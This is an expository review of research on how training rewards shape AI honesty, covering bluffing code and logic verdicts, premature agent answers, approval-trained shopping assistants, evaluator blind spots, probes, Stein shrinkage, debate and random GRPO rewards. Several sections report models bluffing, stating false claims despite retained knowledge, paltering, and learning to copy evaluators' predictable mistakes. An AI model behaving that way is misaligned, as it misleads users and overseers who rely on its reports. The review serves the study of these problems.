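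For the Qwen model, s is 0.89 and W₀/W₁ is 1.04, so κ is about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, pr/b must exceed about 2.1 for "buggy" to become more likely from the start. As the model becomes sure about the working functions, W₀ shrinks, κ falls towards 0 and the threshold falls towards 1. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore make "buggy" less likely at first and more likely later. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of bugs that the Qwen model recognised fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100.

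Training on buggy functions alone removes κ. In the one such run, the share rose to 92% by step 10, but by step 30 the model labeled every function buggy, including the working ones.

Increasing the reward for a demonstrated bug has a similar side effect. Above a ratio of about 2.2, the incentive to say "buggy" outweighs the reward for saying "correct" about working functions. At a ratio of 2, the Qwen model called 79% of working functions correct after 100 steps, compared with 80% before training. At a ratio of 3, its share fell to 45%, and Phi-3.5's share fell from 74% to 52%. A test on buggy functions alone would have made these models look better, since they recognised 93% and 87% of the bugs, respectively.

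The success rate p can also change. When a program checks the attempts, training reinforces the successful ones, which raises p. Meanwhile, as long as p is below the threshold b/r, bluffs replace attempts. The race in the paper's title is between these two changes. The honest verdicts recover if p rises above b/r while attempts are still common, but the collapse seems to be permanent if the attempts run out first.

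### The comparison with a lottery

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker in the logic task with a lottery. When a goal didn't follow and the model said so, it received r with a probability equal to its success rate before training, whether or not its list was valid. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement.

At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker dipped, then recovered and ended with 68 to 85% of verdicts right, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate on new problems rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

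In the two pairs above the threshold, the lottery runs also survived, with 87% and 100% of verdicts correct, but their lists were valid no more often than before. A high enough reward can therefore sustain a true verdict without making the model better at justifying it. Unlike the wholly random rewards that have sometimes raised models' accuracy, this lottery still depended partly on truth, because it gave a reward only when the goal really did not follow.

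Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction for three-level proofs before the runs at a ratio of 0.92 had finished. Their simulation of the race gave each run with the checker a 4 to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker recovered, but they ended at 20%, 36% and 47%, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs. In three runs at the same values of r and b, a model first trained on a reward for valid proofs and lists alone never fell below 67% and ended at 78 to 82%.

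### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that says a goal follows when it doesn't may be lying, or it may no longer know. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model for two-level proofs before reward training, when it still gave the right verdict on about 99% of the goals that don't follow. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed and gave the same verdict on almost every problem. Given a goal that follows and one that doesn't, the probe scored the first higher 92 to 99% of the time. It can't simply have been detecting the answer the models were about to give, because that answer hardly varied.

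The probe's scores had nevertheless moved. Before training, a score above 0 meant that a goal follows. Goals that don't follow averaged between −18 and −9 in models that stayed honest, but between 2 and 13 in the collapsed models, where goals that do follow averaged 22 to 27. With the original cutoff of 0, the probe would classify 55 to 98% of the goals that don't follow as following, in agreement with the collapsed models' false answers.

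The probe may therefore respond partly to truth and partly to the answer the model is about to give, since the two nearly always matched when the probe was fitted. Or the models may have become less sure which goals follow. Either way, they kept the information needed to tell the two groups apart. One run that survived gives some behavioural evidence of this, since its share of correct verdicts fell to 6% at step 80 but was back at 81% by step 120. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the model had had to relearn the logic.

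This is good evidence that the reports changed much more than the underlying knowledge, but only for one small model on an artificial task. The evidence also does not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard, because Bottman and Oblomkov did not alter the internal signal to see whether the verdict changed.

### Agents that answer before they have the evidence

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), Sin, Feng and colleagues asked agents to write down, before each action, which answers they still considered possible. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. After looking under cups 1 and 3, it may write that cups 2 and 4 are still possible and then name cup 4 anyway. Training that rewards correct final answers rewards this guess half the time.

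In a simulated world, a program can calculate the exact probability of each answer after every observation. Sin and colleagues used these probabilities to reward an agent's actions. When two cups are left, lifting another one scores 0 and naming one scores −7.42, even if the guess is right. What the agent writes about its beliefs is not rewarded, but each training step adjusts it along with the action.

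They trained three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had written that several answers were possible, the original models still answered 3 to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. After training, this fell to between 0.1 and 2.2%. The next table compares the models before and after training on new versions of the games used in training. A line counts as exact if it names all the answers the evidence allows and no others.

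| Model | Answers given too early | Exact belief lines |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.2% → 34.7% | 47.8% → 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.1% → 34.5% | 46.8% → 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.9% → 43.1% | 48.4% → 45.5% |

The first model's belief lines improved because more of them were readable. On new visual puzzles, all three models wrote exact belief lines less often than before. Accuracy still rose by an average of 17 percentage points across three benchmarks, compared with models that wrote no belief line, because the agents collected more evidence before answering. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate. Rewarding correct final answers, with a similar training method, lowered accuracy by one point on average.

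The training therefore had more effect on when the agents answered than on what they believed. The phrase "against their own beliefs" slightly exaggerates, because an agent that thinks cups 2 and 4 are equally likely doesn't contradict itself by guessing 4. Its mistake is presenting a guess as a finding. The written line is also a report, so the experiment shows better agreement between a report and an action, not between a report and an internal state.

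Rewarding the line directly did not work. When only the line earned a reward, one model's accuracy on the training games stayed at about 24.5%, and its accuracy on household robot tasks fell from 34% to 20%. When both the line and the action earned rewards, the agent wrote exact lines more often, but it was also more likely to act on its mistakes. When its line named a single answer while the evidence still allowed several, it answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% when only the action earned a reward.

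### Training for approval

In both experiments, a program could calculate what a good report or action would be. When people rate the answers, the reward depends on what those people can see. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested shopping assistants built on Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant had private information about the cheapest product, which either confirmed that the product had the feature, ruled it out or didn't cover it. For Llama-3-8B, the table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

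| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of the responses got the highest satisfaction rating. A claim that the product has the feature is rewarded like "correct" in the code task, because the user gives a good rating before finding out whether the claim is true.

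Liang and colleagues also asked the assistant multiple-choice questions to find out whether it had come to believe its claims, and used the probability of its answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the assistant's claims. It is 0 if every claim matches the belief, and also 0 if every claim contradicts it, because a consistent liar still pays attention to the truth. It is 1 if the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. Training for approval raised the index by about 0.29.

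Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. That fits the last row of the table especially well, because the prompt included the information that the product lacked the feature. The index is weaker evidence for this conclusion. Suppose an assistant has perfect beliefs, half the products have the feature, and it claims the feature for all of those and for 80% of the rest. Its claims are still related to its beliefs, since every product it says lacks the feature does lack it, but the index is already 0.67. The index would also rise if the beliefs became less informative while the claims stayed the same.

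Multiple-choice answers are also reports, though the model is under less pressure when giving them than in a sales conversation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses four kinds of test on beliefs implanted by further training. Multiple-choice questions fall under the first, direct questioning. The others test whether the belief affects tasks only indirectly related to it, whether it survives challenges, and how the model judges its own outputs. An experimenter could ask the shopping assistant to fill in a stock database or predict which products customers will return. If it listed the feature as missing in the database but still promised it to customers, the case that training had changed only its reports would be much stronger.

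Comparing a model's claims with its beliefs also fails to catch some misleading answers, and training the model to say only what it believes would not eliminate them. An assistant may truthfully say that a fund has had strong returns but leave out its high risk, which is called paltering. In Liang and colleagues' analysis of users' purchases, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed.

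### When truthful and honest agents coincide

The assistants misled users about something the users could have checked later. The problem is harder when developers can't check the answer to a question even during training. In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. Friedl and colleagues turn it into a mathematical problem.

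One formal model represents the world as a network of causes and effects, and the agent's beliefs as a second network that may be wrong. The agent has a way of answering for every possible change to the world, such as a wind gauge breaking at a weather station. An agent is truthful if it gives only truthful answers under every such change, and honest if it gives only honest ones.

Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide under two conditions. First, the agent's observations must be enough to determine the answer. The football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time doesn't meet this condition, however capable he is. Second, the agent must be capable enough. Richens and Everitt's theorem then implies that its beliefs about causes are nearly correct. When the remaining errors are small enough, the agent assigns the true answer a probability above one half,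 so its honest answer is true. The result depends on that theorem's assumptions, including that the agent's answer does not affect the facts.

A reward for true answers can encourage honesty even when the first condition fails. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee gets a reward of 1 for each correct call, following the linesmen earns 0.99 on average and contradicting them earns 0.01.

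A reviewer's mistakes may do no harm if they are random. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a player was onside and the reviewer gets a random 20% of calls wrong. The reviewer will agree with "onside" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the honest answer is still the best one. But if the reviewer always misses a certain kind of offside, the agent gets more reward by repeating the mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that when training includes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every agent that gets the highest possible reward is dishonest.

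### Why flawless feedback is not enough

Developers could try to avoid this by training only on cases they judge correctly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to review code from a human engineer's labels. The training labels are all correct, but some new programs contain flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training could produce a model that reports what it believes about the code or one that predicts what the engineer would say.

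| Program | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Agent that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no bug | correct | correct | correct |
| Training: obvious bug | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| New: subtle bug | correct | buggy | correct |

Both agents get a perfect score in training, so more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. They differ only on programs that the engineer misjudges, which the developers have excluded because they can't label them correctly.

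The general theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour and is *indifferent* between equally capable agents. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such training may produce the agent that predicts the evaluator. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that resembled the intended one only during training.

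Developers can reduce the problem by asking for evidence they can check. An engineer who can't see a subtle bug can still run a counterexample and watch the program fail, as in the bluffing experiments. Counterexamples let engineers check the answer "buggy" for many more programs, but they don't help confirm that a program is free of bugs.

### Whether training is indifferent

Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. If training is indifferent between the honest agent and the one that predicts the evaluator, it follows almost immediately that training may produce the one that predicts the evaluator. The proof's main contribution is to show that such an agent can get a perfect score in training. The proof does not establish how likely training is to produce that agent, and a method that produced honest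 agents 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem.

No actual training method is equally likely to produce every agent that scores well. The result depends on the network's design, its initial parameters and what it learned earlier. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, two models had the same reward rule in the final stage of training, but one ended up mostly bluffing and the other mostly honest, depending on their earlier training. The models earned different amounts of reward, so this doesn't directly test the assumption that all high-scoring agents are equally likely, but it does show that the reward rule alone may not determine the outcome.

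It is harder to tell whether training tends to produce honesty. One argument that it does is that an honest agent is simpler, because it needs a model only of the code, while an agent that predicts the engineer also needs a model of the engineer. This is less convincing for a language model, which has already learned from its training text what people tend to say about code, including their mistakes. To make the model predict the engineer, post-training may only have to connect the question to that knowledge. To make it honest, post-training has to connect the question to the model's internal representation of the bug, and it isn't obvious which connection is easier to learn.

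Sin and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. They trained agents only in worlds where a program could calculate the exact probabilities, but the agents also became more patient on household robot tasks without such probabilities. The share of premature answers fell from between 49% and 62% to between 20% and 29%. A good habit learned on checkable tasks can thus carry over to other tasks. But this training gave the agents no incentive to imitate an evaluator with predictable blind spots.

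The theorem makes other assumptions that favour the developers. One is that the agent and the people questioning it divide the world into the same variables. If an advanced system used very different concepts, as Taylor suggests it might, it could be unclear what would count as an honest answer to a human question.

### Using a model's internal states

The theorem does not cover training that depends on the model's internal states as well as its behaviour. If developers could read beliefs directly, they could reward the model whenever its answer matched what it believed, even if they didn't know the right answer.

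A probe gives only an indirect reading of what the model believes. A probe fitted to programs that the engineer labels correctly may learn to detect either "has a bug" or "the engineer would say that it has a bug", because the two are the same for all of those programs. The probe is then ambiguous in the same way as the agent. Training could also change the internal signal without changing the belief. The logic task gives reason for caution, because with its original cutoff the probe would have counted most of the collapsed models' false answers as honest.

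The second difficulty may be manageable. Bottman and Oblomkov cite 2026 work by Fel and colleagues, who found that a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score was part of the reward. This held as long as training did not work backwards through the probe to calculate which changes in the model's activity would raise the score.

### An experiment with a known blind spot

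Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on models with hidden knowledge and on whether honesty learned on easy questions extends to hard ones. Code review suits such experiments because experimenters can insert bugs into working functions and so know the right answers. They could build an artificial evaluator that misses one kind of bug, such as loops that stop one step too early, but otherwise labels functions correctly. The model would first read documents describing this weakness, so it could predict the evaluator's mistakes. It would then train only on functions that the evaluator labels correctly.

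On new functions with the kind of bug the evaluator misses, an honest model would answer "buggy", while a model that predicts the evaluator would answer "correct". A model that can't find these bugs would also answer "correct", so the experimenters should train a separate copy of the model to produce counterexamples for such functions, and use only the functions on which the copy reliably succeeds. This would rule out a simple inability to find the bug, though it would not prove that the original model detects the bug when it gives a verdict. The experimenters should also test working functions, because a model that called every function buggy would otherwise look honest.

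If training tends to make models honest, most models should report the bugs even though they could predict that the evaluator would miss them. The experimenters would have to repeat the test with different starting parameters, model families and blind spots, because a single success could depend on how hard one blind spot was to learn.

To test whether using internal states helps, experimenters could split the models into two equal groups and give one group an extra reward when a model's verdict agrees with a probe of its internal states. They would fit the probe before this training, using only functions that the evaluator labels correctly, then compare the two groups on the functions it mislabels. A third group should receive extra rewards of the same average size at random, to separate the effect of the probe's information from the effect of a larger reward. The experimenters could also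 alter the internal signal that the probe measures. If this changed the verdicts but not the model's ability to write counterexamples, the signal would probably represent the planned answer, and rewarding agreement with it would not reward honesty.

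## How a component unrelated to truth can reduce error

The random extra rewards in such an experiment might change how accurate a model is. A component of a learning process is *truth-irrelevant* if it carries no information about which answers are true, such as a coin toss or a pull towards a number fixed in advance. Such a component can reduce error, but only in a learner that was not already making the best use of its evidence.

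### A limit on uninformative signals

Let X be a learner's evidence and Z a signal that is independent of the evidence and the truth taken together. A learner that uses both follows some rule d(X, Z). If we fix the signal at a value z, we get a rule d(X, z) that uses the evidence alone, and the learner's expected error is the average over these rules:

E[error of d(X, Z)] = Σ P(Z = z) × E[error of d(X, z)].

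An average cannot be lower than its lowest term, so at least one rule that ignores the signal does at least as well as one that uses it. Suppose a forecaster's evidence gives rain a probability of 0.7, but she tosses a coin and reports 0.8 for heads and 0.6 for tails. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.22, but reporting 0.7 would lower it to 0.21.

The words "taken together" are necessary. Neither a coded text nor its random key reveals anything about the original message by itself, but together they reveal all of it.

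The argument also assumes that the truth does not react to the learner. Foster and Vohra's procedure for guaranteed calibration needs randomness because it must work even against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster were predictable, such an opponent could make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

Real learners rarely make the best use of their evidence. Some experiments have found that a random reward raises a model's accuracy, which means the model could improve without learning anything new about which answers are true.

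### Pulling one estimate towards zero

Suppose an instrument measures a quantity m with an error that averages zero and has a variance of 4. If we take the reading x as our estimate, the expected squared error is 4. If we multiply the reading by c, the estimate misses by c(x − m) − (1 − c)m, and the expected squared error becomes

4c² + (1 − c)²m².

The first term comes from the noise and shrinks as c gets smaller. The second is the error we introduce by pulling the estimate towards zero. Halving the reading makes their sum 1 + m²/4, which is 2 when m = 2 but 26 when m = 10. Halving helps whenever m is within about 3.5 of zero.

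The best choice of c is m²/(m² + 4), which is 0.5 for m = 2 and 0.96 for m = 10. Some pull towards zero would therefore always help, but its best strength depends on m, which we don't know. We can instead choose the strength using outside knowledge about quantities of this kind. If they follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 4, and so does the measurement error, halving the reading gives the best possible estimate.

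Without such knowledge, no estimator beats the plain reading for every possible true value. As Vassend, Sober and Fitelson recount in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, statisticians proved in 1951 that for one normally distributed quantity, any estimator that does better than the plain reading for some true values does worse for others.

### Stein's result for three or more quantities

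Charles Stein showed in the mid-1950s that this stops being true when we estimate three or more quantities and care about the total error. Suppose we have p readings with independent, normally distributed errors of variance σ². We fix a target for each quantity in advance, and let D² be the sum of the squared distances between readings and targets. The James–Stein estimator, published in 1961, multiplies each reading's distance from its target by

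1 − (p − 2)σ²/D².

Its expected total squared error is below pσ², the error of the plain readings, whatever the true values are and whatever targets we choose. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) note in *Reversing the Stein Effect* that the error is only 2σ² if the targets are exactly right. The next table gives the expected total error for ten quantities with a variance of 4 and a target of zero.

| True value of all ten | Plain readings | Halving | James–Stein |
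|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 260 | 39.0 |

Halving is better when the true values are 2, but it is disastrous when they are 10. The James–Stein estimator adjusts, because the readings themselves show how strong the pull should be. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between the *true* values and the targets. By the same reasoning as for one quantity, the best multiplier is

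S/(S + pσ²) = 1 − pσ²/(S + pσ²).

We don't know S, but noise adds σ² on average to each squared distance, so D² averages S + pσ². Substituting D² for S + pσ² gives 1 − pσ²/D². Because D² varies by chance, 1/D² is too large on average, and replacing p with p − 2 corrects for this. With two quantities, p − 2 is zero, so there is no pull.

So the target can be completely uninformative, but the strength of the pull depends on evidence. This is consistent with the limit on uninformative signals, because the plain readings were not the best use of that evidence.

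Vassend and colleagues also give an explanation from the statistician Stephen Stigler. The line that best predicts readings from true values has a slope of 1, but we want the line that predicts true values from readings, and noise makes that one flatter. With only two quantities, both lines pass through both points, so they coincide. This explains the direction of the correction better than it explains why at least three quantities are needed, because a line that is free to take any height corresponds to pulling the readings towards their own average, which is guaranteed to help only with four or more quantities.

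### What the guarantee leaves out

Stein's guarantee covers the total error, not the error on each quantity. If nine of the ten true values are 0 and the tenth is 10, the James–Stein estimator lowers the expected total error from 40 to about 32. The error on each of the nine falls from 4 to about 2.3, but the error on the tenth rises from 4 to about 10.7, so the estimator is a poor choice for someone who cares mainly about the unusual case.

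In the best-known application, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris pulled the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat towards the group's average of 0.265. The adjusted figures predicted the rest of the season better than the unadjusted ones. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, also used such methods to estimate how common a disease was. The quantities need not be related. Efron and Morris later added the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball problem, and the mathematics still applied.

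The car example shows that these estimates can be inconsistent if treated as beliefs. Suppose 40% of a sample of cars are foreign. Pulling this figure towards the average of all 19 figures, about 27%, gives an estimate below 40%. But we could equally have recorded that 60% are domestic, and pulling that towards roughly the same average gives an estimate below 60%. A learner that accepted both estimates would believe that foreign and domestic cars add up to less than 100% of cars. Pulling the figures towards their average lowers expected total error whichever percentage we record, so minimising that error does not by itself produce a consistent set of beliefs.

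When the target is chosen also matters. Perlman and Chaudhuri imagine a lost starship whose crew know their own position but not that of a space station, which differs from theirs by a random error. Citing Stein's theorem, one officer proposes sending a probe to a point slightly closer than the ship is to some arbitrary target, such as Earth. But the crew's 400 home worlds lie symmetrically around the ship. If the crew pick one at random as the target, the pulls in different directions cancel on average and only add noise, so the expected error increases.

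The theorem still holds, because it requires a target that is independent of the measurement error. Pulling readings toward such a target helps because noise tends to carry them away from it, which isn't true of a target that someone picks afterwards by looking around the readings. Perlman and Chaudhuri conclude that a pull is only as good as the prior information behind it. This is a little too strong for targets fixed beforehand, which always help somewhat, but the bottom row of the table shows how small the gain is when the target is far off.

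### Groups that share less

A restriction on who sees which results can also be unrelated to truth. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of researchers, whom we can picture as doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works with probability 0.501, but they know only that the figure is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better to her, then updates by Bayes' rule on her own results and those of her contacts.

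The new drug cures one more patient per thousand on average, but chance typically shifts the number cured by about 16, so an unlucky run can lead doctors to give it up. Once they all have, nobody collects more evidence about the new drug and the group never corrects its mistake. If everyone sees every result, a misleading batch influences the whole group at once. In a ring, where each doctor hears only from two neighbours, a few usually keep trying the new drug, and the others return to it after seeing their later results. Zollman found that sparse networks were slower to agree but more likely to agree on the truth.

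Research on stomach ulcers may have gone wrong in this way. In 1954 a large study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria, probably because it used an unsuitable stain. Most researchers dropped the now accepted theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and few looked again for decades.

A ring contains no information about which drug is better. It helps because each of Zollman's doctors prescribes whatever looks best now and ignores what the group could learn from trying the alternative. A group that planned its trials well could share everything and still assign some doctors to the drug that looked worse. A later model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the apparently worse option at random, fits this explanation. Rings perform better when researchers do this 5% of the time, but fully connected groups perform better when they do it 35% of the time.

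Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the benefit is also confined to hard problems. They ran the model at least 10,000 times per setting. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Smaller batches of patients increased the advantage, and larger groups of doctors reduced it. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group settled on the better drug in 99.12% of runs. The ring did so in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

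In Zollman's original setting, the mistake that the ring network prevents is also small, since the wrong drug fails one extra patient in a thousand. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether real research communities fall within the narrow range where sharing less helps. They also cite a model in which some members only want to sway the group, and in that model better-connected groups do better.

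The public's beliefs may also depend on how scientists are connected. In *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake*, Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025) simulate people who learn from scientists. In their simulations, a highly connected scientific network makes an unbiased public less likely to favour the correct theory, while a biased public does best with a moderately connected one. In his survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex". That seems fair, so "share less" is poor general advice.

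### Coherence among a model's own answers

A learning method can use information about truth without truth labels, which state the correct answers to the training questions. Text prediction does this, as do methods that train or prompt a language model to make its answers agree with one another.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a given model assigns to the whole set. This equals the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the answers before it. The most coherent set may differ from the set of individually most likely answers. In the paper's example, the probability that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries is 0.3, while four combinations without mayonnaise have probabilities of 0.175 each. Mustard is the most likely sauce for burgers, at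 0.35, but the most likely pair is mayonnaise on both.

To find coherent sets of answers, the algorithm starts with an answer to every question. It then repeatedly picks a question, shows the model the other questions and their current answers as examples, and samples a new answer to the one it picked.

Coherence can raise accuracy. Suppose a model has to judge eleven claims that it knows are either all true or all false, such as consequences of a single theory. It leans the right way on each claim with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If it judges the claims separately, it gets 60% right on average. Giving all eleven the verdict it leans toward on most of them raises its average accuracy to 75%. But if the probability is 0.4, coherence lowers average accuracy from 40% to 25%, and at 0.5 it makes no difference.

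Coherence therefore amplifies whatever tendency the model already has. A learner that used its evidence perfectly would be coherent from the start, so a gain from this method shows that the model had information it was not using.

The proof by Qiu and colleagues assumes that some questions are labelled. Many sets of answers fit a few labels by luck, and a standard remedy is to penalise sets that take many bits to describe. Coherence with its sign reversed is such a number of bits. They prove that the best penalty of this kind is derived from the closest available approximation to the process that generates the correct answers. "Best" means that it maximises a lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases, so the theorem does not compare coherence with other ways of training. The theorem also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which holds only roughly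 for language models. The experiments optimise coherence without any labels, and for that case they offer a conjecture, not a proof.

In the main experiment, a Llama model with a billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems in each of 100 runs. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds of resampling. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but picking that round requires knowing the correct answers, and the best of 40 noisy scores overstates the method's performance. The model's developer reports 44.4% on this type of problem with a different prompt, so the method may mostly have recovered ability the model already had.

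Early runs were unstable and sometimes collapsed onto answers that were highly coherent but often wrong. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original prompt, which works somewhat like a pull towards a fixed target.

Another experiment used coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deliberately "incorrect but convincing" ones to small groups of related, difficult mathematics problems. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters tended to give the deceptive solutions higher probabilities. But when Qiu and colleagues measured how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than separately, the honest ones scored higher. A false step that looks plausible in one solution may conflict with the others. However, GPT-5 had simply been asked to write deceptive solutions and had not been trained to make them consistent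 with each other.

### Debate and training to persuade

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its side, whether or not that side is right. One might expect this reward to cause the same harm as training for approval, which taught Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants to promise features that products lacked.

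*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, although the debaters were not trained to make the judge accurate and the judge was not trained on their debates. The judge's accuracy did not improve when models were trained to persuade it as "consultants", each arguing alone for one assigned answer.

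A possible explanation is that a true answer usually has more evidence in its favour. Suppose a story contains six passages that support the true answer and two that seem to support the false one. If each debater finds only one passage, the judge sees equal evidence for both answers, but if they find every passage, the judge sees six against two. If this explanation is right, more skilled debaters would make the judge less accurate on a question where the misleading passages outnumber those that support the true answer.

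Judges seem to benefit more from seeing both cases than from rebuttals. They were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Single-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn debates. Either the models were poor at refuting each other or the judges did not benefit from their refutations.

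*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the time of Anthropic's Claude 2 model, describes a related experiment in which human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, argued about long stories that the judges could see only in quoted excerpts. The judges reached about 84% accuracy, roughly ten percentage points higher than with single consultants, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultations. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude 2-based debaters to win, and the judge's accuracy rose even as the debaters on the false side became more effective.

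The rewards for persuasion contain no truth labels, but information about truth enters through the quotations and the judge's ability to weigh them. If the debaters could invent quotations, or if the judge ignored them, nothing would connect winning with truth. Labels can also enter through the judge, which in the Claude 2 experiments was a model that had trained on correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues describe debate as a special case of coherence optimisation in which each side rewrites its argument in response to the other's. Their proof covers only that exchange, not the judge or the reward for winning, so it does not explain why training to persuade should reduce error.

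### Systems that are wrong throughout

The usual objection to coherence is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false, as in a well-constructed conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the search for coherence starts from what a model has already learned. A model that has read a great deal of text gives most conspiracy theories a low score because they conflict with so much of what it has learned, and better reasoning exposes less obvious conflicts. They add that mistaken ideologies have usually failed when they clashed with new observations.

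This reply works for isolated errors, such as a wrong date that conflicts with everything else the model knows about a war, but less well for errors that recur throughout the training text. The theorem favours the closest approximation to the process that generates correct answers, whereas a pretrained model approximates what people write. Krestnikov's small models could not filter out errors that all followed one false rule, and coherence would make such a model apply the rule more uniformly. New observations could correct the model, but the correction would then come from the observations rather than from coherence. Qiu and colleagues concede that the damage to accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the questions are far from anything the labelled examples cover.

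In debate, the corresponding worry is that the judge has a blind spot. If a certain fallacy always convinces people, training to persuade will teach debaters to use it. An opponent can point out the fallacy, and developers can train judges on questions with known answers and tell them to stay undecided unless the case is complete. The talk on debate presents these safeguards but also gives reasons they may not be enough. After months of practice, the human judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7% of the questions. For some questions, even the simplest argument for the truth may be too complicated for any human judge to follow.

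Those remaining mistakes are less serious if different judges make them on different questions, because a majority vote among several judges would then remove most of them. Adding judges will not help if they all go wrong on the same questions. Giving the same debates to several independent judges and comparing their mistakes would show whether they do.

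## What random and incorrect rewards do to a model's accuracy

In 2025, researchers replaced the reward in a standard training method with a random one, and a language model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points. A random reward can help only a learner that makes poor use of its evidence, so either the model already had most of the ability it needed, or the higher score is a misleading measure of what it learned.

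### How a group of answers becomes an update

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers often use with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer. Like the training in Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiments, GRPO compares each answer with a group of answers to the same question. To calculate an answer's *advantage*, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect.

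If a fair coin decides each reward, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 are as likely as 0, 1, 0, 1, which reverse every advantage. The two updates are opposites, so the average update is zero. The average is still zero if most of the answers are right. As Shao, Li and colleagues point out in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), most of the rewarded answers will then be right, but so will most of the penalised ones.

Each update still moves the model, so training becomes a random walk. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that behaviour can drift on average even when the updates average zero. Suppose a model uses some method 27% of the time, a log-odds of −1. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes this to 50%, and lowering them by 1 takes it to 12%, for an average of 31%. From a starting point of 73%, the same two updates would give an average of 69%. This drift does not favour methods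 that lead to true answers.

Clipping changes the average effect of random rewards. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far they can move the model. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the batch, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. If the probability has fallen by more than 20%, only a positive advantage has an effect. Random rewards therefore tend to push a token back after a large change. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.02, this happens below 0.016 and above 0.024. But a token that starts at 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so clipping can only push it up. Shao and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry favours whatever the model already does often.

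### The gains on Qwen and their absence elsewhere

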